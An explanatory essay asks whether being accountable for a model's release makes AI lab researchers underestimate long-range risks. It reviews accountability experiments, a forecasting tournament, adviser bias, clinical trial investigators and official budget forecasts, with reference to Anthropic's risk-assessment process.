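# Does accountability for outcomes make AI lab researchers worse long-range risk forecasters?

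## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

Companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, rely heavily on their own staff to judge how dangerous those models are. The staff know the models well, but they are also accountable for whether the models ship and succeed. Half a century of psychology experiments suggests that having to answer to others changes how people judge, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. One worry is that this accountability makes lab researchers worse at forecasting risk ten or more years ahead than they would be with no stake in the product.

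In an invented case, a researcher's team is due to release a new model in three weeks. A colleague drafting the safety assessment asks her how likely the model is to cause serious harm within ten years. She thinks the chance is about 20%. If she writes that down, the release will probably be delayed while people investigate. Her manager has promised the date to customers, part of her pay depends on the product doing well, and nobody will know for years whether 20% was a good estimate.

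Real labs put people in roughly this position. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, internal experts assess the dangers of its models and draft a risk report every three to six months. Colleagues comment on the draft. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the company's development and deployment plans. Much of this rests on judgement. In February 2026 the company had to decide whether a new model had crossed its risk threshold for automating AI research. A risk threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a lab has said it will add safeguards or change course. Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Having a stake in the answer can sway assessments like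 these more than it can sway ones settled by measurement.

The claim has a modest version and a bold one, and they need different evidence. In the modest version, a researcher would have forecast long-range risks better if she had the same knowledge but no part in the release. In the bold version, insiders, who work at companies developing frontier models, forecast those risks worse than outsiders do. For that to be true, the damage to insiders' forecasts from having a stake in the release has to outweigh the benefit of what they know and outsiders don't. No study has randomly assigned lab researchers to be accountable for a release or to have no part in it, so nobody has measured the damage directly.

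### Answering for accuracy and answering for delivery

"Accountability" covers many different arrangements. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter written for American intelligence agencies, define it by who must answer to whom for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences for passing or failing. The invented researcher answers to her manager, and through the manager to executives and investors, for a working product on an agreed date. Her pay, her next promotion and her standing among colleagues depend on whether she delivers it.

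What people are held accountable for matters most here. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe two pure types. Under process accountability, people answer for how they did the work, with little regard for the results. Outcome accountability is the reverse. A school, for example, can judge its teachers on lesson plans and clarity of delivery, or on pupils' test scores. Most real systems are hybrids. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of banks that cap the risks a trader may take. The trader can earn a lot within the cap but can be fired for making "too much money" by breaching it.

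A lab can run several of these systems at once. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The policy expressly limits the review to procedure, not the quality of the resulting decisions, so this is process accountability for the company. Anthropic's staff may also be accountable for outcomes in their work on the product.

Outcome accountability can mean answering for whether one's forecast came true (accuracy accountability) or for whether a product or project shipped and succeeded (delivery accountability). The difference is easy to miss in a phrase like "accountable for results", but it can reverse the incentive. Someone who answers for accuracy gains by finding out the truth and stating it, while someone who answers for delivery can lose by forecasting danger, because that forecast could stop the delivery.

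There are many experiments on accountability (*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266), but few compare accountability for process with accountability for outcomes. Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, found nine with enough data to pool. In five, the experimenters scored how accurately participants predicted or judged something, such as how well job applicants would perform. In the other four, participants negotiated a sales contract, came up with product ideas or worked through a computer simulation. No participants in the nine experiments forecast the dangers of a product while accountable for its launch.

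The largest and most realistic of these experiments tested only accountability for accuracy. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) describe a ten-month tournament with up to 137 questions on world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a certain date. They told the outcome group that only accuracy would count, and nobody in that group had a part in the events they were forecasting. Outcome accountability improved forecasts in this tournament. That supports scoring people on their forecasts, but it is little evidence about labs, where researchers help produce the outcomes they forecast.

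A few studies come closer to accountability for delivery. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes one in which Pitesa and Thau had people make simulated investment decisions on someone else's behalf. Those who expected to explain the outcome more often took risks likely to profit themselves at the other party's expense. Tetlock and Mellers recount how the food company Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth, partly by shifting the dates of shipments and paying early for services they had not yet received, at a cost to the firm. In both cases accountability for delivery distorted people's conduct, but neither case involved forecasting distant risk, as the claim about labs does.

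Delivery accountability also comes in degrees. Tetlock and Mellers borrow a formula from the economics of contracts, w = s + by, where w is pay, s is a fixed salary, y is the output the employer values, and b is the rate at which pay rises with output. If y is the success of a model, a product lead with a large shareholding has a high b. A safety researcher on a flat salary may have a b near zero, though if the company's survival depends on the next release, b is at least slightly above zero for everyone. If the claim is right, forecasts should become more distorted as b rises. Comparing people at the same lab would therefore, in principle, test the claim better than comparing everyone inside the labs with everyone outside.

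### Three ways a stake could do harm

The researcher could report less risk than she believes there is, or she could come to believe there is less. Some failure modes, the specific ways a system can go wrong, might also never occur to her. Each of these problems can lead to the same low risk estimate, but they need different remedies.

Underreporting needs no self-deception at all, and a little arithmetic shows how it could work. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that raising an alarm delays the release, at a cost of 1. Suppose that the harm, if it comes, has a size of 20 on the same scale, and that the researcher answers for all of it. She raises the alarm when the probability times the harm exceeds the cost of delay:

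p × 20 > 1, which means p > 5%.

Now suppose she answers for only a tenth of the harm. Most of it would fall on strangers, years later, when she may have changed jobs, and the blame would be spread across a whole company. The harm she answers for is now 2, and the rule becomes:

p × 2 > 1, which means p > 50%.

Her belief is 20% in both cases, but she speaks up only in the first, where 20% is well above her threshold for raising an alarm. If she is asked for a probability instead, she can get the same effect as keeping quiet by writing 4%.

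Tetlock and Mellers make a related point by imagining three intelligence analysts who look for signs that a country is developing nuclear weapons. All three are equally good at telling real signs from noise. One hates false alarms and so misses many real programmes, another hates misses and so raises many false alarms, and the third weighs the two errors equally. Tetlock and Mellers argue that unless accountability changes how well people handle evidence, it can only change the mix of errors. On this view, the quiet researcher may be as able a forecaster as ever but require too much evidence before giving a warning.

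In the same example, someone who must answer for a harm of 100 would raise the alarm at a 1% probability, which is roughly the position that Dick Cheney, then the American vice-president, reportedly took on terrorists obtaining a nuclear weapon. Responsibility raises the threshold only when it is lopsided, so that a person answers in full for the delay but only in small part for the harm.

Biased belief is harder to catch, because the person is sincere. Psychologists call the general process motivated reasoning: weighing evidence, often unknowingly, so that it favours a conclusion one wants. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, set out when to expect it. Their model starts from what people know about the audience they will face and whether they have already taken a position:

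- People who know the audience's views and have no prior commitment tend to shift their stated views towards the audience.
- People who don't know the audience's views, and have no prior commitment, tend to criticise their own thinking in advance and weigh more sides of the question.
- People who have already committed themselves put most of their mental effort into justifying the commitment.

Their experiment supported all three predictions. The middle condition is the one that improves thinking, and it is hard to find in a lab three weeks before a release. The researcher has a fair idea of what her manager hopes to hear, which encourages her to underreport risk. She has also spent a year or more building the model, and that commitment encourages her to collect reasons why it is safe. But the theory also complicates the claim. If the lab's leaders plainly want bad news and reward it, the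 same tendency to tell an audience what it wants to hear should lead her to report more risk. Whether delivery accountability lowers the reported risk therefore depends partly on what the audience wants.

Missing a failure mode is a different kind of error because it occurs before anyone assigns a probability. Anthropic's policy lists choosing which threats to assess as a separate step, before the evidence about each one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the researcher lists four ways the model could cause serious harm, gives each a 2% probability, and reports a total of 8%. Suppose also that those figures are correct but that she never considered a fifth way, which has a probability of 12%. The true total is then 20%, assuming that no two happen together. Her estimate is less than half the true total, even though she was honest and unbiased about everything on her list. Responsibility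 for shipping could plausibly cause this by keeping her attention on faults that block a launch, such as crashes and bad answers, and away from slower or stranger ones. This hypothesis about attention needs its own evidence.

The distinction affects how to read surveys of lab staff. Someone who was only underreporting should give the 20% figure if the survey is anonymous, but anonymity will do little to change the answer of someone who has sincerely talked herself down to 4%. Neither anonymity nor sincerity helps with a failure mode that nobody mentions, though a good list of failure modes from a colleague might.

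### What counts as a worse forecast

"Worse" can mean at least three things, and a stake in the product need not affect them equally. The first is poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that about a fifth of the things she calls 20% likely happen. Checking this takes many forecasts. Skill also requires more than calibration, because someone who always gives the long-run average can be well calibrated without telling anyone anything useful.

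A second measure, the Brier score, also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It adds up the squared distances between the forecast and what happened, and lower is better. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a forecaster gives a 75% chance to one of two possible outcomes, and so 25% to the other. The 75% outcome happens. The score is

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125.

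On this scale 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Had the other outcome happened, the same forecast would have scored 1.125. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.5 whatever happens. (Some studies count only one of the two terms, which halves every score on a yes-or-no question, so figures from different studies may not be comparable.)

A forecaster expects her best Brier score when she reports exactly what she believes, which explains much of the gap between accuracy and delivery accountability. If she believes p and reports q, her expected score is worse than the honest one by 2(q − p)². For the invented researcher, who believes 20% and writes 4%, the difference is 2 × 0.16², or about 0.05. So a lab that scored her on accuracy would give her only a slight reason to be honest, and she wouldn't be scored until the question resolved, up to ten years on, whereas the release is in three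 weeks.

The third sense of "worse" is missing failure modes. Neither score measures this reliably, because both apply only to questions that someone has thought to ask. A forecaster can score very well on twenty questions about known dangers even if the list omits the one that matters most.

It also matters whether the forecast is about capability (what AI systems will be able to do, and by when) or risk (the harm that follows). A person can expect AI to automate most AI research within three years and still put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, because she trusts the safeguards. Someone else can expect slow progress but a dangerous outcome. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its risk reports, where evidence about what a model can do is one input to the overall risk assessment, alongside the threats it might pose and the measures against them.

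If accountability for delivery distorts researchers' forecasts, the error should appear mainly in their forecasts of risk. Predicting that the next model will be very capable doesn't threaten a launch and may help raise money, so a stake in the company could, if anything, push capability forecasts up. Inside knowledge should also help most with capability forecasts, since staff see models and test results before anyone else does. A lab researcher could therefore predict next year's AI capabilities better than outsiders and still be too optimistic about where they lead, so a strong record on capability forecasts would be only weak evidence against the claim.

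## What happens to judgement when people must answer for results?

Experiments disagree on whether people judge worse when they answer for results than when they answer for how they reached a judgement. Laboratory studies from the early 1990s onward seemed to show that they do, and if that were true in general, the claim about AI labs would need little more support. But the largest experiment found the opposite, and one of the best-known early results has failed to replicate. The evidence that bears most directly on labs concerns who people answer to and whether they have already taken a position.

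### The case against answering for outcomes

Simonson and Staw (1992) tested ways to stop people putting more money into a losing investment, a habit psychologists call escalating commitment. Two of these were kinds of accountability. According to Sluga's doctoral thesis on accountability, *Hour of Judgment*, people who expected to explain how they had decided put in less additional money after bad results than people who expected to answer for the outcome. A lab deciding whether to press on with a model after a worrying test is in a similar position, so this result would matter a good deal if it were reliable.

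The original finding probably isn't reliable. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) copied the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They found no effect in a second experiment either, which had more participants and a stronger form of accountability. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to replicate the finding.

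An older experiment by Staw (1976) is closer to the situation of a researcher who has spent a year on a model. Staw reported that people invest more in a failing project if they were responsible for choosing it. The evidence here is also mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support from a preregistered replication, in which researchers fix their plan before collecting data, but another attempt to replicate the finding failed outright.

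Other early experiments measured the quality of judgements rather than spending. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) had people judge the attitudes of others. According to *Contingencies*, de Langhe's thesis reviewing this work, those who answered for process were more consistent and better calibrated than those who answered for outcomes. Brtek and Motowidlo (2002) found that people who answered for process judged managers' leadership potential from an interview more accurately, apparently because they paid closer attention and took more notes.

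Nobody has explained this difference well. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that outcome accountability adds pressure without telling people how to do better, and they suspected that stress was also to blame. Sluga doubts both explanations, because process accountability also gave people little guidance in most of these experiments, and the only study Sluga knows of that measured stress found similar levels under both kinds of accountability. It is also unclear whether process accountability makes people look at more evidence. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found no difference in how much information people looked up, but Dalla Via and colleagues, who tracked eye movements, found that process accountability led to more searching.

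Process accountability also loses its advantage on some tasks, as de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, showed. In their first experiment, 131 students predicted how popular various mobile phones would be with elderly customers. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. Each student made 120 predictions and saw the right answer after every one. For some students, each feature simply added to a phone's popularity:

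popularity = 1 + 3a + 2b + c,

where a, b and c are 1 if the phone has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. (The real scores also included some random noise.) For the other students, the features interacted. A phone with none of the three scored 1, and so did a phone with all of them, but a phone with only the first scored 7. Knowing any one feature on its own told them nothing.

On the additive task, students who answered for process made smaller errors. On the interacting task the kind of accountability made no detectable difference, although the process group reported thinking more systematically on both. A second experiment, with 87 students, gave the same pattern. On its additive task the average error was 2.46 points under process accountability and 2.73 under outcome accountability, on a scale from 0 to 10. (Patil and colleagues describe this work as showing that outcome accountability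 helps on interacting tasks, but neither experiment found a reliable advantage for it.)

De Langhe and colleagues' explanation is that having to justify a method pushes people to look for rules about single factors, which helps only when such rules work. Long-range AI risk looks more like the task in which factors interact. The harm a capability does depends on the safeguards around it and on who can use it, so adding up separate factors could miss a lot. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that lab researchers would forecast distant risks better if they answered for their process instead of outcomes. The advantage of process accountability may not be robust even on easier tasks. The later article *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports the finding stated in its title.

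Patil and colleagues raise another problem with most of these comparisons. Participants who answered for process usually didn't know what the experimenters counted as a good process, whereas those who answered for outcomes often knew exactly what standard they had to meet. Process participants also tended to be interviewed about their thinking, which may have made them feel that someone valued it, while some outcome participants just got a bonus for right answers. So part of the benefit of process accountability may have come from not knowing what the audience wanted, or from being treated with respect. It might do much less good inside a company, where staff know the written procedures.

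### When answering to someone improves thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on accountability and concluded that it makes people think more carefully and self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know what their audience thinks. The audience must care about accuracy, and about how people reach their judgements rather than getting a particular result. In a 2017 interview with the magazine Government Executive, Tetlock added that people need to respect the audience. He said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement at all.

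A 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues shows how much timing and audience matter. They asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty and university tuition. Some didn't have to justify their opinions to anyone. Others expected to justify them to a liberal, a conservative or a stranger whose politics they didn't know. Some people wrote down their private thoughts before stating a position, and others afterwards. The researchers scored these thoughts for complexity, from 1 (seeing a single side of the issue) to 7 (weighing several considerations and how they connect).

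| Who people answered to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| A stranger with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to defend their views to a stranger whose opinions they didn't know made people's thinking more complex if they hadn't yet taken a position, and less complex if they had. Taking a position narrowed people's thinking only when they also expected to defend it.

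Someone who hasn't committed to a view can still change her mind if she thinks of a good objection. Once she has stated a view, changing it makes her seem to lack conviction, so she defends it instead. Insecurity may make this worse. In Fox and Staw's 1979 business simulation, decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when they had little job security and answered to a sceptical board.

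In the 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people moved their stated views towards those of a liberal or conservative listener only if they had written down their thoughts first. This surprised the researchers, who had thought of agreeing with one's audience as close to automatic. The shift shrank a good deal once they allowed for what those thoughts were. It seems that people imagined how the listener saw the issue and partly persuaded themselves. The invented researcher might write 4% while still believing 20%, or might come to believe 4%. The experiment suggests that an audience with known views can produce some of both.

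None of this shows whether anyone's judgement became more accurate, because opinions on the death penalty can't be scored as right or wrong. Tetlock and Kim (1987) come closer to testing accuracy, finding that accountability made people less overconfident when they predicted what other people were like. Making the task seem more important has made people more overconfident, so knowing that the stakes are high may not be enough to curb lab researchers' overconfidence.

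Accountability may affect experienced staff with colleagues to please differently from volunteers in a laboratory. In 1999 Brown ran a simulated meeting, described in *Do the Right Thing*, with account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies. They gave their opinions of 12 advertisements, saw some market research, and then predicted how much consumers would like each one. Account and research staff gave the market research more weight if they expected to justify their predictions, while creative staff gave it less. Each group leaned towards the kind of evidence that its own part of the agency respects. Accountability also made people more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate.

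If labs work like this, accountability won't push everyone's forecasts in the same direction. After seeing the same test results, a product engineer and a safety researcher could disagree more than before, because each expects to explain her forecast to different colleagues. Both could also become more confident. However, Brown's participants were predicting the success of advertisements in an exercise, and no real launch depended on their answers.

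The hypothetical researcher whose model is due for release in three weeks falls short of most of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. One condition is that she has not already formed an opinion. She had worked on the model for a year or more, and already had an opinion when her colleague asked about the risk. Someone who had never worked on the model could meet this condition, at least the first time they assessed it.

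She also knows roughly what her manager hopes to hear. If people outside the company were also going to read her estimate, and she couldn't guess what they wanted, she might think harder about objections, but her manager would still be the one influencing her pay.

It is less clear whether the researcher's manager cares about accuracy. He may sincerely want to know the truth, but a delay will be obvious long before anyone can score her estimate, so he can hold her accountable only for the delay. A lab can also review its procedures, but checking that she completed the required steps doesn't show how well she weighed the evidence. She is most likely to meet the condition from Tetlock's interview, since she may well respect the people she answers to.

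These are conditions for accountability to improve thinking, so failing them doesn't necessarily make her thinking worse than if she answered to nobody. The 1989 results suggest that the effect depends on which condition she fails. Among people who hadn't taken a position, those with a liberal or conservative listener thought in about as complex a way as those who answered to nobody, but the listener changed the view they ended up with. People who had to defend an existing position thought in a less complex way than those with no audience. The researcher's year of work on the model may therefore harm her reasoning more than her manager's wishes do, although his wishes could still change her answer.

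### A ten-month test

Most of the early experiments lasted a single session and used questions whose answers the experimenters already knew. Chang and colleagues ran a tournament from August 2014 to June 2015 with questions about future world events. They recruited 1,850 forecasters, nearly all with a degree, through professional societies, research centres, alumni groups, science blogs and word of mouth. Everyone took the same 90-minute training course, which taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened before. They could then forecast up to 137 questions and update their forecasts whenever they liked. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams.

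Chang and colleagues randomly assigned the forecasters to be judged in one of three ways:

- Under outcome accountability, only accuracy counted, however people achieved it. Forecasters got a Brier score whenever one of their questions resolved, about three times a month, and learned where they ranked.
- Under process accountability, accuracy didn't count. Each month forecasters got a score out of 100 for their method. Half of it rewarded habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from other trained forecasters, who rated how useful their written reasoning was.
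- Under hybrid accountability, accuracy and method counted equally.

Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. The outcome group had a Brier score of 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33, where lower is better. The outcome group's advantage over the process group was modest, roughly the difference between putting 63% and 59% on the right answer to a yes-or-no question. The gap was smaller for individual forecasters, who scored only about 0.02 better under outcome accountability than under process accountability. On another measure of error, the average difference between individuals wasn't statistically significant.

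On questions from early in the tournament, individuals in the outcome and process groups did about equally well, but on later ones the outcome group did better. Its combined forecast also pulled ahead of the process group's as each question neared its end date. Chang and colleagues think that people judged on accuracy were free to drop methods that weren't working, while people judged on their method had a reason to stick with the approved one.

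That may be right, but one result doesn't fit it well. In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the training guidelines more were more accurate, yet the group with the strongest reason to use them did worst. Among people working alone, 22% of the process group dropped out, against 14% of the outcome group, which could have affected the comparison a little. Chang and colleagues also tested only one way of scoring forecasters' methods, so a better one might have closed the gap.

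Process accountability helped other forecasters more, because people who had to justify their method wrote more persuasive comments. Forecasters outside the three groups read the comments and could then change their own forecasts. They did so for 10.6% of the comments they read from the process group, 9.9% from the hybrid group and 8.2% from the outcome group. Most of these changes (85%) were improvements, and the size of the improvement didn't depend on which group had written the comment. In a lab, someone else usually makes the final decision about a release, so it matters both that a researcher's estimate is right and that she can explain it.

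Chang and colleagues also looked at forecasters who weren't accountable to anyone. Their combined score was 0.41, much worse than any other group's, but this comparison is weaker evidence because these forecasters had joined after reading press coverage of earlier tournaments, faced fewer entry requirements, used a separate platform, and had no training or feedback. The lack of training probably doesn't explain the gap, because another set of untrained forecasters, who were accountable for outcomes, scored 0.27. The lack of feedback might explain it, since people who never find out how they are doing can't correct their mistakes. It is therefore hard to say how much of the difference came from accountability and how much from feedback.

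### Following bad rules and abandoning good ones

Whether people should answer for method or results also depends on how good the standard method is. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2016) studied two opposite mistakes: conforming to a standard practice that doesn't work and deviating from one that does. Sluga reports that when experimenters held people to a specific standard that didn't suit the task, those people did worse than people who answered for outcomes. Conforming takes little effort, and if things go badly, people can say they followed best practice. People who answer for outcomes don't have that excuse. They are freer to experiment, but at first they may struggle and feel they have been asked to predict the unpredictable.

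Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to guess whether students had graduated with honours, based on three of each student's grades. They gave people a rule, which was to guess "honours" if at least two of the grades were As, and told them it would be right 70% of the time. People who were paid and evaluated for accuracy were more likely to deviate from the rule, and they did worse than people who weren't, as de Langhe recounts. In a flight simulator, however, the freedom to deviate seems to have been useful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found that pilots improvised better during periods of change if they answered for outcomes rather than process.

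For AI risks ten or more years away, nobody has a rule with a known success rate, so it is harder to tell which mistake someone is making. A researcher who answers for completing a list of safety tests might follow it faithfully even though it leaves out the danger that matters. One who answers for delivery has a reason to skip a slow test, even a good one. With the student grades, people gave up a good rule because they hoped to find a more accurate one, whereas this second researcher would gain from skipping the test even if she had nothing better to replace it with.

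### What carries over to labs

The tournament rewarded accuracy, which delivery accountability doesn't, and forecasters learned within months how accurate they had been. Over ten months, a forecaster would have received about thirty scores, each giving her a chance to notice if she was too confident or too slow to update. A lab researcher who forecasts harm within ten years may have to wait the full ten years for one result.

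An AI lab researcher may wait years to learn whether a long-range risk forecast was right, but she gets quick feedback on other things. Within weeks she learns whether the model shipped, whether customers liked it and how her manager took her risk estimate. If she learns from feedback as the tournament forecasters did, she could get better at giving estimates that cause no trouble. Nobody has tested this in a lab. Still, the tournament's main lesson, that people adapt to what they are scored on, could support rather than weaken the claim that accountability for outcomes makes lab researchers worse at forecasting long-range risks.

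Chang and colleagues think their findings apply best to forecasts one to two years ahead, and they leave open whether outcome accountability would help as much where people have fewer chances to learn. *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), a volume from the American National Academies, warns that accountability "is no panacea" and recommends carefully controlled field trials before intelligence agencies rely on it to improve their analysts' judgement, and the same caution makes sense for AI labs.

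The findings on commitment may apply to AI labs better than the tournament findings do, because they don't depend on how quickly results come in. A lab could also test them. If having to defend earlier work narrows a researcher's thinking, her account of a model's risks should be more balanced before she joins the project than three weeks before the model's release.

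## In other fields, do people responsible for a project forecast it worse than bystanders?

People responsible for a project usually forecast it too optimistically, but few studies show that the responsibility itself misleads them. A doctor running a trial or a manager at NASA also knows the project better than a bystander does, and probably chose the work because they expected it to succeed. To isolate the effect of having a stake in the outcome, researchers have to assign stakes at random.

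### Taking sides in a sale

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) used a simulated sale of a company. The 112 participants were split into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller, a buyer's adviser and a seller's adviser. All four read the same information about the company. The advisers commented on their client's valuation and suggested prices in reports that both sides could read. Then each adviser gave another valuation that only the experimenters would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Advisers earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of $14 million, the valuation given by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors.

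An adviser could only lose money by favouring the client in this private report. Even so, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Moore and colleagues don't explain how they assigned the roles, but participants didn't choose them, and everyone had the same information. Expertise and self-selection are therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

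The advisers knew that their role had affected their estimates, but they underestimated how much. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their private figure by about $0.9 million, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these account for only $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap. The advisers also judged their own accuracy poorly. In a follow-up experiment with another 112 people, 57% of advisers bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

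The gap between the two sides was about as large in the advisers' private valuations as in their public reports, even though the private answers were confidential and advisers were paid for accuracy. This suggests biased belief rather than underreporting, because advisers who were only humouring their clients should have dropped the bias in private.

The bias didn't differ detectably between advisers who got a flat $9, those who earned more if their client got a better price, and those who depended on the client to reward them with future business. Even the flat-fee advisers, who gained nothing from a better price, leaned towards their client. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to a partisan swayed people's private beliefs more than pay did. If so, a safety researcher on a flat salary could lean towards a release simply because she works for people who want it. But there were only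 about nine advisers for each combination of role and pay, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of money. Payments of a few dollars are also weak evidence about the effect of owning shares in an AI company.

The follow-up experiment varied how well advisers knew their clients. Advisers who never met their clients leaned towards the client's side by $1.4 million on average, and the others by $3.5 million, but that difference could be due to chance.

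A weakness of the design is that every adviser argued for a price in public before giving a private one, so the bias may come from having a side, from having taken a position, or from both. Both usually apply to a lab researcher close to a release, so separating the two causes would help more in explaining her error than in predicting it.

Moore and colleagues also tested professionals. They gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five awkward accounting problems. Some auditors read that the company had hired them, and others that they were working for an outside investor. Those hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The difference was modest, but the auditors had no real client to please and good reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction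 for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this kind of process moral seduction, because professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

### Investigators and their own trials

Clinical trials come closer to a real project with a deadline than the company valuation does, since valuing a company isn't the same as forecasting and nobody's career depended on the sale. Public registries also record what the people in charge of a trial promised. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials. The 740 who replied estimated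 the probability that their trial would find a statistically significant benefit on its main measure, recruit as many patients as planned, and finish by the date in the registry.

| What investigators forecast | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A positive main result | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 |
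| Finishing on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 |

These Brier scores count only one of the two squared terms, so a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The investigators did no better than that on their main results and much worse on recruitment and timing. About 27% of trials finish on schedule, and a forecaster who gave every trial that chance would have scored 0.14 on timing.

The investigators' forecasts of their trials' main results were too high overall, but they still helped distinguish successes from failures. If one picks a trial that succeeded and one that didn't, there is about a three in four chance that the successful one had the higher forecast. Poor calibration accounts for 0.06 of the 0.25 score for these forecasts, and without it the investigators would have scored about 0.19, clearly better than guessing. For the forecasts of timing, poor calibration accounts for 0.41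 of the 0.52 score, and the remaining 0.11 is hardly better than the score for giving every trial the true on-time rate of 13%. Inside knowledge of a trial seems to have hardly helped investigators predict whether it would be late.

Some of the forecasts were too high even on generous assumptions. Researchers often design a trial to have 80% power, which means it has an 80% chance of showing that the treatment works if the effect is as large as they assume. Even an investigator who was certain of that effect should therefore forecast about 80%, but 22% of investigators gave their trial at least a 90% chance. Another 15% gave theirs a 10% chance or less.

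Optimism about trial recruitment is so common that people in the field have made up laws about it. *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* quotes Muench's Third Law, a rule that one should divide the number of patients promised for a study by at least ten.

Benjamin and colleagues didn't ask anyone else to forecast the same trials, so their study can't show whether investigators' stake in their trials caused these errors. They mention an earlier study of neurology trials, which found that the trials' co-investigators were no more optimistic about the treatments than independent experts were. Perhaps most specialists overrate treatments in their field, whoever runs the trial. The errors on timing also look like the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take, which can occur even when people don't answer to a boss or a funder.

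The survey also had a low response rate, with only about one investigator in six replying, and it didn't pay them for accuracy. Some may have overstated their confidence in their own trial. So the trials show that responsible experts can be badly calibrated about their own projects, especially about the parts they manage themselves, but they don't show that bystanders would have done better.

### Deficits that were always about to shrink

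Government budgets allow more comparisons because some forecasters are responsible for the budget and others aren't. A finance ministry that predicts a shrinking deficit can put off raising taxes or cutting spending. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts from 33 countries with what happened.

| How far ahead | Budget balance too optimistic by (% of GDP) | Economic growth too optimistic by (percentage points) |
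| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Two years | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Three years | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The two columns are related. For each percentage point by which growth fell short of the forecast, the budget came out worse by about half a per cent of GDP. A ministry can therefore make its budget look better by assuming slightly faster growth, and Frankel points out that nobody can prove what an unbiased growth forecast would have been. A lab could have the same freedom in the subjective parts of its risk assessment.

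The bias grew with the length of the forecast, which is the most worrying result for anyone interested in long-range forecasts. Honest errors should also get larger further ahead, but there is no reason for them to become more one-sided. Frankel's explanation is that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. If the same is true of AI labs, their forecasts of harm in ten years should be more distorted than their forecasts of harm next year. However, Frankel's data stop at three years, and many of the three-year forecasts come from the 2000s, a decade that ended in a deep recession. A recession that few people foresee makes forecasters look too optimistic whether or not they have a stake in the outcome, so part of the bias may be bad luck.

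Official forecasters did worse when the economy was far from its usual path. For every 1% that output was above trend, their three-year budget forecasts were too optimistic by about another 0.3% of GDP. They were also too optimistic in slumps. They seem to have expected booms to last and slumps to end.

Countries that use the euro agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, but in booms their forecasts were even more biased. Each 1% of output above trend added about 0.5% of GDP to the bias in their three-year-ahead forecasts, compared with 0.3% across all countries. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a follow-up study, found that most euro countries over the limit predicted every year until the crisis of 2010 that they would soon be under it. If crossing a lab's risk threshold means an expensive delay, risk estimates may similarly cluster just below the threshold.

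Countries hoping to join the euro, by contrast, were too optimistic in their growth forecasts but not in their budget forecasts during the five years before they were admitted. Frankel suggests that because admission depended on their actual budgets, the countries kept those in line and had no reason to exaggerate in their forecasts.

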